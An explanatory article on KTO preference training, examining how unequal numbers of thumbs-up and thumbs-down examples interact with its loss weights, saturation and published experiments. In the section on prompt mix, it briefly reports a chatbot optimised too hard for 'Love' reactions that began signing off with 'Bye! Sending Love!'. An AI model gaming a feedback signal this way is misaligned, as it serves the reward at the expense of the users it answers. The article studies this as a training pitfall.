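# Unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples in KTO training

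## How KTO learns from separate good and bad examples

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method for training a language model on single responses that people have marked good or bad, without comparing them with other responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built the method on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that account, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. KTO is appealing mostly for a practical reason, which is that a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer can collect this kind of data cheaply.

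In KTO, a prompt with a response marked good is a desirable example, and one with a response marked bad is an undesirable example. User feedback rarely yields equal numbers of the two. Users of one product may approve four answers for every one they reject, while users of another hardly ever press the approval button. The class ratio is the number of desirable examples to undesirable ones, so 1:10 means ten undesirable examples for every desirable one. Whether an unequal ratio matters depends on how KTO turns each label into a change to the model.

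### Pairs and single responses

Training on feedback usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen responses token by token. SFT can't make use of bad responses. To learn from those, developers long relied on comparisons. They fitted a separate reward model to people's choices between two answers, then trained the language model against it with reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) replaced both steps with a single loss function. Their method, DPO, takes a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, with the largest adjustments where the model ranks them in the wrong order.

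Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for the TRL training library, gives toy examples of a preference pair and a single labelled response. The preference pair contains the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". The single labelled response has the same prompt, the response "blue" and the label True. The dataset doesn't need a matching record with the response "green" and the label False.

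KTO's training data can be imbalanced because its examples don't have to come in pairs. Every DPO pair contains one good and one bad response, so the two classes are always equal in number. DPO can't use a response without a partner, but KTO can. Developers who already have pairs can also split them, turning n pairs into 2n labelled examples at a class ratio of 1:1. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in most of their experiments, though they called the assumption that rejected responses are bad naive. A rejected response may be decent and have lost only to a better one.

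### The loss function

Without a partner to compare it with, a response needs some other yardstick. Version 4 of the KTO paper starts from the implied reward of a response y to a prompt x:

r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the policy, meaning the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before KTO began. A reward of zero means that both give the response the same probability. Training should push r up for desirable responses and down for undesirable ones. KTO compares r with a reference point, z0, and converts the difference into a value v:

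desirable example: v = λ_D · σ( β · (r − z0) )

undesirable example: v = λ_U · σ( β · (z0 − r) )

The loss is the average of λ − v over the training data, where λ is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label. Both weights are 1 by default, and raising one makes every example of that class count for more. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Beta (β) controls how quickly the curve flattens as r moves away from z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest values from 0.01 to 0.10 for larger models that have been through SFT, and from 0.10 to 1.00 for smaller models that have not.

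For example, suppose the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.30 and "green" 0.10, and training has moved the policy to 0.60 and 0.05. The implied rewards are log 2, or 0.69, for "blue" and −0.69 for "green". In this example, β = 1, z0 = 0.2 and both weights are 1.

| | "blue" (desirable) | "green" (undesirable) |
|---|---|---|
| Implied reward r | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Distance on the right side of z0 | 0.69 − 0.2 = 0.49 | 0.2 + 0.69 = 0.89 |
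| Value v | σ(0.49) = 0.62 | σ(0.89) = 0.71 |
| Loss, 1 − v | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Both losses were 0.5 before training, when r and z0 were zero. The policy has since doubled the good response's probability and halved the bad one's. These changes are equal on a log scale, but the bad example has the lower loss because the reference point, z0, is now above zero. A good response's r must therefore exceed z0 before its loss falls below 0.5, while a bad response's loss is already below 0.5 when r is zero.

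Training updates the model according to the slope of the loss. For each example, the slope with respect to the response's log probability has a magnitude equal to the loss weight times β times σ(1 − σ), where σ is the logistic value just computed. The factor σ(1 − σ) peaks at 0.25 when r equals z0 and shrinks towards zero as r moves away from z0 in either direction. It is 0.24 for "blue" and 0.21 for "green", so both examples still contribute substantially to training.

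Longer responses can move much further because their log ratios add up over many tokens. A desirable response with r = 6 has a factor of only 0.003, so it is saturated and hardly changes the model any more. Setting λ_D to 10 raises the push to 0.03, still about an eighth of what a fresh example gets at a weight of 1. A loss weight only multiplies the remaining slope, whereas a lower β can move the example back to the steep part of the curve. At β = 0.1, the same response gets a push of 0.023 without any extra weight, more than seven times its push at β = 1.

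Saturation also affects examples that the policy gets badly wrong. A desirable response that the policy has made far less likely, with r = −6, produces almost no update, whereas DPO would update on a badly misordered pair at close to full strength. Ethayarajh and colleagues see some benefit in this, since real feedback is noisy and a "good" response with a very low reward may be mislabeled. They also acknowledge that some hard examples are labeled correctly, in which case KTO may underfit, and they suggest countering this with a lower β and more passes over the data.

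Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's implementation, gives the same loss with the weight outside the value function, as w(1 − v), which multiplies out to the version above. Unlike the implied rewards here, the rewards that TRL logs already include the factor β, so a logged reward of 0.6 at β = 0.1 is an implied reward of 6.

### Estimating the reference point

In theory, z0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, or the average implied reward over responses that the policy itself would write. It measures how far the policy has drifted overall. If training makes a good response more likely through a change that raises rewards across the board, z0 rises too and cancels the gain. The policy therefore has to learn what sets the good response apart. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z0 while training Zephyr-β-SFT, a 2023 model, its score fell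 by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark.

Measuring the drift properly would mean sampling new responses from the policy throughout training, which is slow, so KTO estimates it from mismatched prompts and responses. The software takes a microbatch, the handful of examples that pass through the model together, and shifts the responses by one place, so that the first prompt gets the second response, the second prompt gets the third, and the last prompt gets the first. It averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, replaces the average with zero if it is negative, and uses the result for every example in the microbatch.

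With four examples, the mismatched log ratios might be 0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. They average 0.2, the value of z0 in the worked example. If they were −0.6, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, the average would be −0.2 and z0 would be set to zero. The software treats z0 as a constant when it updates the model, so the updates are not chosen to lower the loss by shifting this reference point.

KTO deliberately pairs prompts with the wrong responses to estimate how far the policy has drifted in general. Correctly matched responses are in the data because somebody found them good or bad, so their rewards tend to be extreme and are a poor measure of that drift. Using mismatched pairs requires an extra pass through the model, and the resulting estimate has known flaws. Replacing negative averages with zero biases it upwards, while the policy may learn to make bad responses unlikely after any prompt, which lowers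 the average. Because the mismatched responses come from the training data, an unequal ratio of desirable to undesirable examples can also shift the estimate.

If the reference model has already been through SFT on the desirable examples, z0 soon falls close to zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues allow developers to fix it there instead of estimating it. They consider the estimate necessary when there was no SFT, or when SFT used data from outside the KTO set. A microbatch of one has no second example from which to make the mismatched pairs the estimate needs. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per microbatch, however large the effective batch.

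### Why one class runs short

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, 79.8 percent of 563,612 thumbs ratings from users between October 2024 and November 2025 were thumbs-up, a class ratio of about 4:1. The monthly share ranged from 72.8 to 83.7 percent. The dataset has almost exactly the same number of ratings for each full month, so the 79.8 percent is closer to an average of the monthly shares than to the share across all ratings users gave. Users also chose whether to rate, and they may be more likely to rate an answer that was notably helpful or notably bad.

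The 4:1 ratio also doesn't carry over to other products. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analysed a public chatbot deployment where thumbs-up reactions came to 2.6 percent and thumbs-down to 2.2 percent, close to an even split. More importantly, the right remedy depends on what caused the ratio, which the ratio alone doesn't show.

**Examples were discarded or never collected.** Random discarding is relatively easy to correct for. If a developer randomly keeps 100 of 1,000 desirable examples, those 100 have on average the same effect per example as the full set, and setting λ_D to 10 restores the expected total effect at the start of training. The weights that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for unequal classes roughly follow this logic. Reweighting doesn't restore the variety of the 900 discarded examples, so the training signal is noisier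 and covers a narrower range of examples.

Missing feedback is a harder problem, because it is seldom missing at random. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 percent of user messages, since satisfied users often just leave. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used an even sparser signal, the "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which about 0.1 percent of the model's messages receive. They labelled every other message 0 and repeated the positive examples until these made up 10 percent of a million-example dataset. They were training a reward model rather than running KTO, but KTO would face the same difficulty, because most of the zeros are answers that nobody reacted to, many of them presumably fine. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom react to a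 refusal with "Love". Correcting such labels requires a better signal or a stricter rule for what counts as undesirable, since giving the rare class more weight does not change them.

**The imbalance may reflect a model whose responses are mostly good or mostly bad.** A strong model on easy prompts will get mostly approval, and a weak one on hard prompts will get mostly disapproval. Collecting more data of the same kind won't change the proportion. Developers then choose loss weights according to what they want training to emphasise, rather than to restore a balance that was lost. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally favour a slight tilt towards the desirable class, but suggest that the reverse may work better when avoiding harm is the priority, as in preventing toxic output. If the rare class has too few distinct examples to learn from, developers need to get more by using harder prompts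 for a model that seldom fails, or responses from people or a stronger model for one that seldom succeeds.

Desirable and undesirable examples may come from different kinds of prompt, a possibility that Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) raised in the first version of *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. A model that writes well but codes badly will get its thumbs-up mostly on writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly on coding prompts. Suppose the desirable examples are 800 writing and 200 coding prompts, and the undesirable ones are 200 writing and 800 coding. The class ratio is 1:1, so checking the totals would not reveal the problem. But the data contains few bad essays and little good code, so the model may learn to tell essays from code instead of good responses from bad ones.

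Loss weights for whole classes can't correct this, because λ_U multiplies the loss on every undesirable example by the same factor, whatever its prompt. Jung and colleagues proposed weighting each undesirable example by how common its kind of prompt is among the desirable examples, relative to how common it is among the undesirable ones. In the example above, bad essays would get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and bad code 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the undesirable class would have the same mix of prompts as the desirable one. The June 2025 revision of the paper defines the method without this step, so it's hard to call it an established remedy. The problem does occur in practice. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions to a chatbot cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often leave one to say goodbye. When they optimised a model too hard for those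 reactions, it began to close its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!"

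## The first tests in 2024: discarding up to 90 percent of the desirable examples

The first evidence on unequal classes came from an experiment with a different purpose. Ethayarajh and colleagues had trained most of their KTO models on split preference pairs, so every desirable example had an undesirable partner with the same prompt. KTO's loss never compares the two, but the partner might still help. A good and a bad answer to the same prompt push the model in opposite directions. Where the answers are alike, such as in topic or tone, the pushes partly cancel, leaving the effect of their differences. If KTO relied on this, its success with split pairs would be a poor guide to how well it works on thumbs-up data, where a prompt usually has only one response.

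To find out, the team broke up the pairs by discarding desirable examples. The imbalance was a by-product of this design, but the team listed KTO's ability to "handle extreme data imbalances" among the paper's three main findings.

### Breaking up the pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B, which Meta released in early 2023, on data from three public collections of human preferences. In Anthropic-HH, crowdworkers chose between two replies from a chatbot. OpenAssistant consists of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and SHP consists of Reddit comments ranked by their votes. The researchers removed larger and larger random fractions of the desirable examples and kept all the undesirable ones.

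Discarding 90 percent of the desirable examples from 1,000 pairs leaves 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable examples, a ratio of 1:10. At most 100 of the undesirable examples still have the desirable example they were paired with. For this ratio, the team set the undesirable weight λ_U to 1 and the desirable weight λ_D to 13.33, following their rule for unequal classes. These settings give the desirable examples a third more total weight than the undesirable ones.

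The comparison model was a Llama-7B trained with DPO on the full dataset. For each test prompt, GPT-4 compared a model's answer with the SFT target, the response in the dataset that SFT would have taught a model to imitate, and picked the better one for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred its answer. GPT-4 compared KTO's and DPO's answers with the same fixed responses, many of which people had written, and never directly with each other.

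The team reported that they could discard up to 90 percent of the desirable examples and KTO would still outperform DPO. Elsewhere in the paper they were more cautious, writing in one place that KTO can "match or exceed" DPO and in another that it matches DPO. They plotted the win rates but didn't state them in the text, and they gave no significance test for the difference between KTO and DPO.

The cautious wording is safer because these win rates are noisy. ContextualAI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the code library behind the experiments, includes an evaluation example with 512 prompts. With that many prompts, if two models each win about half the time, their win rates must differ by roughly six percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, assuming the judgements of the two models are independent.

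The comparison favored DPO in one respect, because for every 1,000 pairs, DPO was trained on 2,000 responses and KTO on 1,100. A developer who had only those 1,100 responses could form at most 100 pairs for DPO, and KTO's advantage over a DPO model trained on those pairs would probably be larger.

The first version of the paper added that a similar trend held when the team discarded undesirable examples instead. Version 4 omits that sentence and gives no win rates for the reversed experiment. The team does remark in an appendix to that version that the same slight tilt towards the desirable class worked best whichever class was scarce. They must therefore have trained models with either class in the minority, but the remark covers only the choice of weights, not how well those models performed.

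### One response per prompt

Discarding desirable examples breaks up pairs, but it also shrinks the dataset and unbalances the classes. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a second experiment that broke up the pairs without unbalancing the classes. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with DPO on the pairs, with KTO on all the responses, and with KTO on one response per prompt. OpenAssistant suits this test because its contributors wrote their replies to each prompt independently, so keeping one reply per prompt gives data that resembles data that never had pairs.

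Keeping one response per prompt cut the training data by 72 percent, which implies that the full dataset averaged about 3.6 examples per prompt. GPT-4 again compared each model's answers with the SFT targets.

| Model | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B without further training | 0.525 | ±0.037 |
| DPO | 0.600 | ±0.037 |
| KTO, all responses | 0.652 | ±0.036 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 0.631 | ±0.036 |
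| Mistral-7B-Instruct, the developer's own chat version | 0.621 | ±0.031 |

The team concluded that KTO with one response per prompt still outperforms DPO, but the lead is 3.1 points and the intervals overlap heavily. They acknowledge that even the 5.2-point gap between full KTO and DPO wasn't significant with GPT-4 as judge, and it became significant only when they paid people to judge. In 214 comparisons per model, people preferred KTO's answer to the SFT target 72.9 percent of the time and DPO's answer 62.1 percent of the time. That evaluation used KTO trained on all the responses, so it doesn't directly support the conclusion about one response per prompt.

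The comparison with untrained Mistral-7B is more convincing. Training with KTO on one response per prompt raised the win rate from 0.525 to 0.631, and the intervals around the two rates don't overlap. KTO can evidently learn a good deal from unpaired responses, whether or not it learns more than DPO.

A similar test on Zephyr-β-SFT supports this. The training data was UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written responses rated by GPT-4. Keeping one response from each pair halved the data. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

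| | SFT only | DPO | KTO, all responses | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TyDi QA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

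Halving the data lowered KTO's score by 3.5 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on BIG-Bench Hard but raised it by 6.5 on TyDi QA, so the averages over all six tests were almost equal, at 39.9 and 39.7. DPO averaged 36.1, barely above the SFT model's 35.9, so beating DPO would on its own be weak evidence for KTO. But the smaller KTO run also beat the SFT model by 11 points on GSM8K.

These experiments answer the original question about pairs fairly well. They don't address imbalance. If the choice of response is random, it falls on a good one about as often as on a bad one, and the class ratio stays close to 1:1. The difference is easiest to see with 1,000 pairs that all have different prompts:

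| Training set | Desirable | Undesirable | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One response per prompt | about 500 | about 500 | 0 |
| 90 percent of desirable examples discarded | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

The evidence that KTO tolerates a 1:10 ratio therefore comes from the Llama-7B runs, and how much those runs prove depends on DPO.

### A low bar at seven billion parameters

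KTO's matching DPO on Llama-7B would mean more if DPO had done well at that size. Before turning to KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO with three other training methods on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using the same three datasets and the same judge. Up to 7 billion parameters, they found "virtually no gains over SFT alone". Only Llama models with 13 or 30 billion parameters reached a win rate of 50 percent against the SFT targets; at 7 billion, DPO's answers lost more often than they won.

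The four methods also performed similarly at this size, and the gaps between them became significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. One of the four, conditional SFT, is far simpler than DPO. It puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each training response and asks for a good one at test time. A comparison that barely separates such different methods may not show much damage from missing data either.

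The team suggested that other setups might show larger gains. A stronger base model could gain more from this stage of training, as could a model whose SFT data looked less like the preference data. In their own setup the two kinds of data were very similar, because they took the SFT targets from the preferred responses in the same datasets.

Without SFT, DPO models rambled and sometimes invented whole conversations after the answer, while KTO models kept responses at roughly their previous length. GPT-4 judged conciseness as well as helpfulness, so the rambling presumably hurt DPO's scores. In this setting, KTO on the full data significantly outperformed DPO at 7 billion parameters (p < 0.01). Some of that lead may come only from the KTO model's ability to stop at the end of an answer, which a model could plausibly learn from far fewer good examples than the full dataset contains.

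### Whether the model had already seen the discarded responses

It therefore matters whether the runs that discarded desirable examples began with SFT, but Ethayarajh and colleagues don't specify this. They refer to a "KTO-aligned" Llama-7B and its "DPO-aligned" counterpart. Elsewhere they contrast "KTO-aligned" models with "SFT+KTO" ones, so these runs more likely went straight from the pretrained model to KTO.

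The code doesn't settle whether SFT came before KTO. ContextualAI released separate KTO and SFT+KTO versions of Llama-7B, and its instructions cover both routes. The first example of training with KTO starts from an SFT checkpoint but saves the result as "llama7b_kto", so a label like "KTO-aligned" is weak evidence of how a model was trained.

If the runs did start from SFT, the model may already have trained on the discarded examples. Suppose a developer runs SFT on the preferred responses from all 1,000 pairs and then removes 900 of them before KTO. KTO uses only 100 good responses, but the model has already learned to imitate the other 900. It mostly has to learn what to avoid, and all the undesirable examples are still in the data. The experiment would then show that KTO doesn't need to repeat good responses already used in SFT. In a product where users seldom press the approval button,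 those 900 labels would be missing from both stages.

A cleaner design would run SFT only on the 100 remaining examples, or start from a model whose SFT used other data. The Zephyr runs did the latter, since that model's SFT used UltraChat, but they kept the classes roughly equal and so don't test the effect of imbalance.

### What the imbalance cost KTO

Even with the starting point known, a comparison with DPO would give only a loose limit on the damage. Let W be a model's win rate. Leaving aside the smaller dataset for the moment, the cost of the imbalance is the difference between two KTO models:

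cost = W(KTO at 1:1) − W(KTO at 1:10)

The finding that KTO at 1:10 does at least as well as DPO means that W(KTO at 1:10) ≥ W(DPO). It follows that:

cost ≤ W(KTO at 1:1) − W(DPO)

The finding would still hold if KTO lost its entire lead over DPO. In the Mistral-7B results, used here only as an illustration, KTO's score could fall from 0.652 to 0.600. That drop of 0.052 is more than two thirds of DPO's gain over the untrained model.

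The Llama-7B result doesn't show that imbalance is harmless to KTO, whichever way the open question about SFT is answered. Without SFT, KTO's lead over DPO on the full data was significant, so the imbalance could have done considerable harm without bringing KTO below DPO. With SFT, the two methods scored about the same on the full data, so the imbalance could have done only a little harm before KTO fell below DPO. But SFT alone did nearly as well as either method, so a KTO run that had learned almost nothing from its 1:10 data would also have kept up with DPO.

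A direct comparison between KTO at 1:1 and at 1:10 would be better, but it would still mix two effects, because cutting 90 percent of the desirable examples changes the ratio and also removes 45 percent of all examples. The Zephyr results suggest that losing about half the data can lower scores by a few points on some benchmarks even when the classes stay equal. A developer could isolate the imbalance by comparing training on 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable examples with training on 550 of each, but Ethayarajh and colleagues do not describe such a test.

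The experiment shows that KTO's performance does not collapse when undesirable examples outnumber desirable ones ten to one. If KTO needed similar numbers of each, or needed most undesirable examples to be paired with a desirable one, it should have done much worse than DPO at this ratio, and it didn't. This was useful in 2024 to developers with ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, because the common alternative was to discard every unpaired response.

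In later lecture slides, *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, Ethayarajh concluded more broadly that KTO's handling of highly imbalanced datasets makes it "more tolerant of production environments". But the experiment's conditions were quite different from those in production. A tenth of three large public datasets still contains many different good answers, whereas a tenth of a small company's feedback may not, and failures do appear in tests that remove 99 percent of a class. In some products, as in the Claude ratings, desirable examples outnumber undesirable ones. The team also discarded examples at random, while users choose which answers to rate.

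## How the loss weights are meant to offset unequal counts

For a 1:10 ratio of desirable to undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1 to reach a particular effective ratio. The effective ratio is λ_D times the number of desirable examples, divided by λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. With 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable examples, these weights give 1,333 to 1,000, or 4:3. With both weights at their default of 1, the effective ratio would equal the class ratio of 1:10.

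The team chose the recommended range for this ratio by experiment. The gradient (slope) of the loss shows why a value near 1 is a sensible starting point and why the balance can worsen later in training.

### Equal pushes at the start

For a single example, an appendix to the KTO paper gives the gradient as:

d · λ · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here z is r − z0, and λ is the loss weight for the example's class. The last term, ∇ log π(y|x), is the direction of parameter change that makes the response more likely. The sign d is −1 for a desirable example and +1 for an undesirable one. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so it makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The factors between d and ∇ multiply to a positive number that scales the update.

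Before the first update, r and z0 are both zero, so each example pushes with a strength of λβ/4. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, the totals are:

desirable: n_D · λ_D · β/4

undesirable: n_U · λ_U · β/4

The factor β/4 is common to both, so the totals are equal when λ_D · n_D = λ_U · n_U, which is an effective ratio of 1. For 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable examples, with β = 0.1 and λ_U = 1:

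| λ_D | Total desirable push | Total undesirable push | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 25 | 1:10 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 1:1 |
| 13.33 | 33.3 | 25 | 4:3 |
| 15 | 37.5 | 25 | 3:2 |

Equal totals matter because desirable and undesirable responses have a lot in common. Suppose nine in ten responses in both classes open by restating the question, and raters don't care either way. At the default weights, 90 desirable examples make that opening more likely with a combined push of 2.25, while 900 undesirable ones make it less likely with a push of 22.5. The model learns to drop the opening only because most of the examples were undesirable. With λ_D at 10, the two pushes cancel, and the model learns from what distinguishes desirable responses from undesirable ones.

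This cancellation is only approximate. The rule uses the number of responses, whereas ∇ log π(y|x) sums contributions from every token in a response. If the undesirable responses are on average twice as long as the desirable ones, they may still change the model more at an effective ratio of 1. The balance also applies to the whole dataset, and a single batch can be far from it because it may contain only one or two examples of the rare class.

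The rule fixes a ratio but not the absolute size of the weights. At a class ratio of 1:10, weights of 10 and 1 satisfy it, and so do weights of 1 and 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues fix one weight at 1 and adjust the other, while Hugging Face advises developers to raise the weight of the less common class. Raising the rare class's weight to 10 makes the whole loss ten times larger than lowering the common class's weight to 0.1. Most of that difference disappears with optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Some of it can return through gradient clipping, because TRL's default settings shrink any gradient whose overall size exceeds 1, and larger weights put more batches over that limit.

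### How saturation upsets the balance

After the first update, the factor σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) is no longer 0.25 for every example. The totals stay equal only if this factor shrinks equally in both classes, and unequal counts give a reason to doubt that it will. At a weight of 10, each desirable example raises its own probability ten times as strongly as an undesirable example lowers its own. If the model partly memorises individual responses, the rewards of the 100 desirable examples will move away from the reference point faster, and their factor will shrink faster too.

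The figures below illustrate this for 100 desirable examples with a weight of 10 and 1,000 undesirable examples with a weight of 1, using β = 0.1. The distances from z0 are invented, and each is on the side toward which training pushes the examples.

| | Desirable: distance from z0 | Desirable: total push | Undesirable: distance from z0 | Undesirable: total push | Ratio of pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
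| Start | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Later | 20 | 10.5 | 5 | 23.5 | 0.45 |
| Later still | 40 | 1.8 | 10 | 19.7 | 0.09 |

A 200-token response reaches a distance of 40 when the probability of each token rises by an average of only 22 percent. At that distance, the undesirable examples again have about eleven times the total push of the desirable ones. This imbalance is slightly worse than it would be if the developer had never set the weights and no example had saturated.

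No constant weight can correct this. Restoring equality in the last row would take a λ_D of about 111, which would have made the desirable push eleven times too strong at the start of training. Lowering β works better in this example. With β = 0.01 and the same distances, the ratio of pushes in the last row would be 0.96. But a lower β also lets rewards move further before the curve flattens, so the distances would probably grow and cancel some of the improvement.

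The loss of push can be harmless, because an example that the policy has already learned needs little more training. It does harm when the policy has memorised 100 particular answers without getting better at writing good ones for new prompts. The undesirable examples then dominate the remaining updates, although the policy still has plenty to learn about good responses. A developer can check for this by comparing the rewards of desirable training examples with those of desirable examples held out of training. If only the training examples' rewards have risen far above the reference point, the policy has mostly memorised those examples.

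With very short responses, saturation can tip the balance towards the desirable class instead. A response's probability can't exceed 1, so its implied reward can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability for that response. If p is 0.30 for "blue", the implied reward can't exceed 1.2, and at β = 0.1 a desirable example with that response stays close to full strength unless z0 moves far away from the reward. An undesirable response's implied reward has no lower limit, because its probability can keep falling towards zero, so its example can saturate. Long responses start from such low probabilities that the upper limit rarely matters.

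The weights also don't depend on whether an example's reward is above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving desirable examples a higher λ_D when their rewards are below the reference point than when they are above it. This would direct more of the extra weight to good responses that the policy hasn't yet learned. They also suggest adjusting β during training.

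### The recommended range and its revisions

In the first version of the KTO paper, from February 2024, the recommended effective ratio was between 1 and 4/3. Version 4 widened the range to between 1 and 3/2. A revision that cites papers from July 2024 still has the narrower range, so the change came after that. For several class ratios, the weights work out as follows, with the more common class at a weight of 1:

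| Class ratio | Weight to change | Effective ratio 1 | Effective ratio 4/3 | Effective ratio 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | λ_D | 10 | 13.33 | 15 |
| 1:4 | λ_D | 4 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 4:1 | λ_U | 4 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 10:1 | λ_U | 10 | 7.5 | 6.67 |

Because the range never goes below 1, it favours the desirable class whichever class is rare. A developer raises the weight of scarce desirable examples past the point of equality, but stops short of that point when raising the weight of scarce undesirable examples.

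For a class ratio of 1:10, the mid-2024 revision mistakenly gives λ_D as between 10 and 10.33, which could mislead anyone copying the example. The upper bound should be 10 × 4/3, or 13.33, the value the team used in its own experiment. A λ_D of 10.33 would produce an effective ratio of only 1.03 instead of 4/3.

Hugging Face's current documentation for TRL, a training library, still recommends the earlier range of 1:1 to 4:3. It also presents the loss in the form used in an early draft of the paper, so the advice probably dates from that draft. The *RLHF* page in the documentation for SWIFT, another training library, gives the same range and attributes it to KTO's authors. LlamaFactory, a third library, describes the two KTO weights in its *Arguments* list of settings but gives no advice on unequal classes.

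All three libraries set both weights to 1 by default, so a developer who loads data with a class ratio of 1:10 and keeps the defaults trains at an effective ratio of 1:10. That is a tenfold departure from an even balance, while choosing 3/2 instead of 4/3 changes the ratio by an eighth.

Some later research has made the two weighted counts equal. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted KTO to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. In its experiments with classes of unequal size, the weights satisfied λ_D · n_D = λ_U · n_U at every class ratio.

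### What the experiments say about the best ratio

The direct evidence for the range is two sentences in an appendix. The team found that an effective ratio of 4:3 worked best on imbalanced data from SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant, regardless of which class was in the minority, and that 1:1 worked best on imbalanced data from UltraFeedback. The appendix gives no scores for these runs and doesn't list the other ratios tried, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Both winning settings were already inside the original range, and they offer no particular support for going up to 3/2.

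On the first three datasets, the best effective ratio was 4:3 whether desirable or undesirable examples were scarce. If the extra weight were making up for the variety a rare class loses along with its numbers, the best ratio would have been below 1 when undesirable examples were scarce. The tilt toward desirable examples seems instead to reflect something about the data or the training setup, and would presumably have helped with equal classes too.

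The team published fuller results for UltraFeedback with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT with λ_U fixed at 1 and five values of λ_D, so the effective ratio equaled λ_D. All scores are percentages.

| λ_D | GSM8K (mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | MMLU (general knowledge) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 | 32.2 |
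| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 58.1 | 32.1 |

Equal weights gave the best score on three of the four benchmarks, which agrees with the appendix's finding for imbalanced UltraFeedback data. Raising λ_D to 1.33, still within the recommended range, lowered the score by 1.5 points on GSM8K but by 7.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, to slightly below the model's score of 46.3 before KTO.

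Small differences in these scores mean little. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test set of 200 problems. If so, the drop from 53.5 to 52.0 is three problems, and the drop from 53.5 to 43.0 at a λ_D of 2 is 21 problems. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gap between its highest and lowest scores is about four problems. The BIG-Bench Hard differences are harder to dismiss as noise, but the benchmark only credits exact matches with the expected answer. A model that starts wording its final answers differently can therefore lose many points without reasoning any worse.

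The scores are most lopsided at a λ_D of 0.5, where an undesirable example counts twice as much as a desirable one. This was also by far the worst setting for BIG-Bench Hard, at 15.8 points below the model's score before KTO. The weighting is close to the loss aversion psychologists have measured in people, who typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Prospect theory inspired the shape of KTO's loss function, but these results don't support copying the theory's weighting of losses. The parallel is also loose, because λ_U applies to every response labelled undesirable, whether its reward is above or below the reference point.

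The best ratio can change with the loss function, even on the same balanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a version of KTO that saves memory by omitting the reference model, and reported its results at a λ_D of 1.75, outside both versions of the recommended range. Moving λ_D to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered that version's GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard scores by several points. A developer who changes the loss would be wise to tune the weights again.

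All the scores in the table come from training with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. They show how the model responds to the effective ratio when every example has a weight between 0.5 and 2. At a class ratio of 1:100, keeping the same effective ratio requires a λ_D of 100, which gives each desirable example so much influence that the updates become noisy.

### When to favour the undesirable class

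Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest favouring the undesirable class for tasks such as preventing toxic output, which would put the effective ratio below 1. They report no experiment on this.

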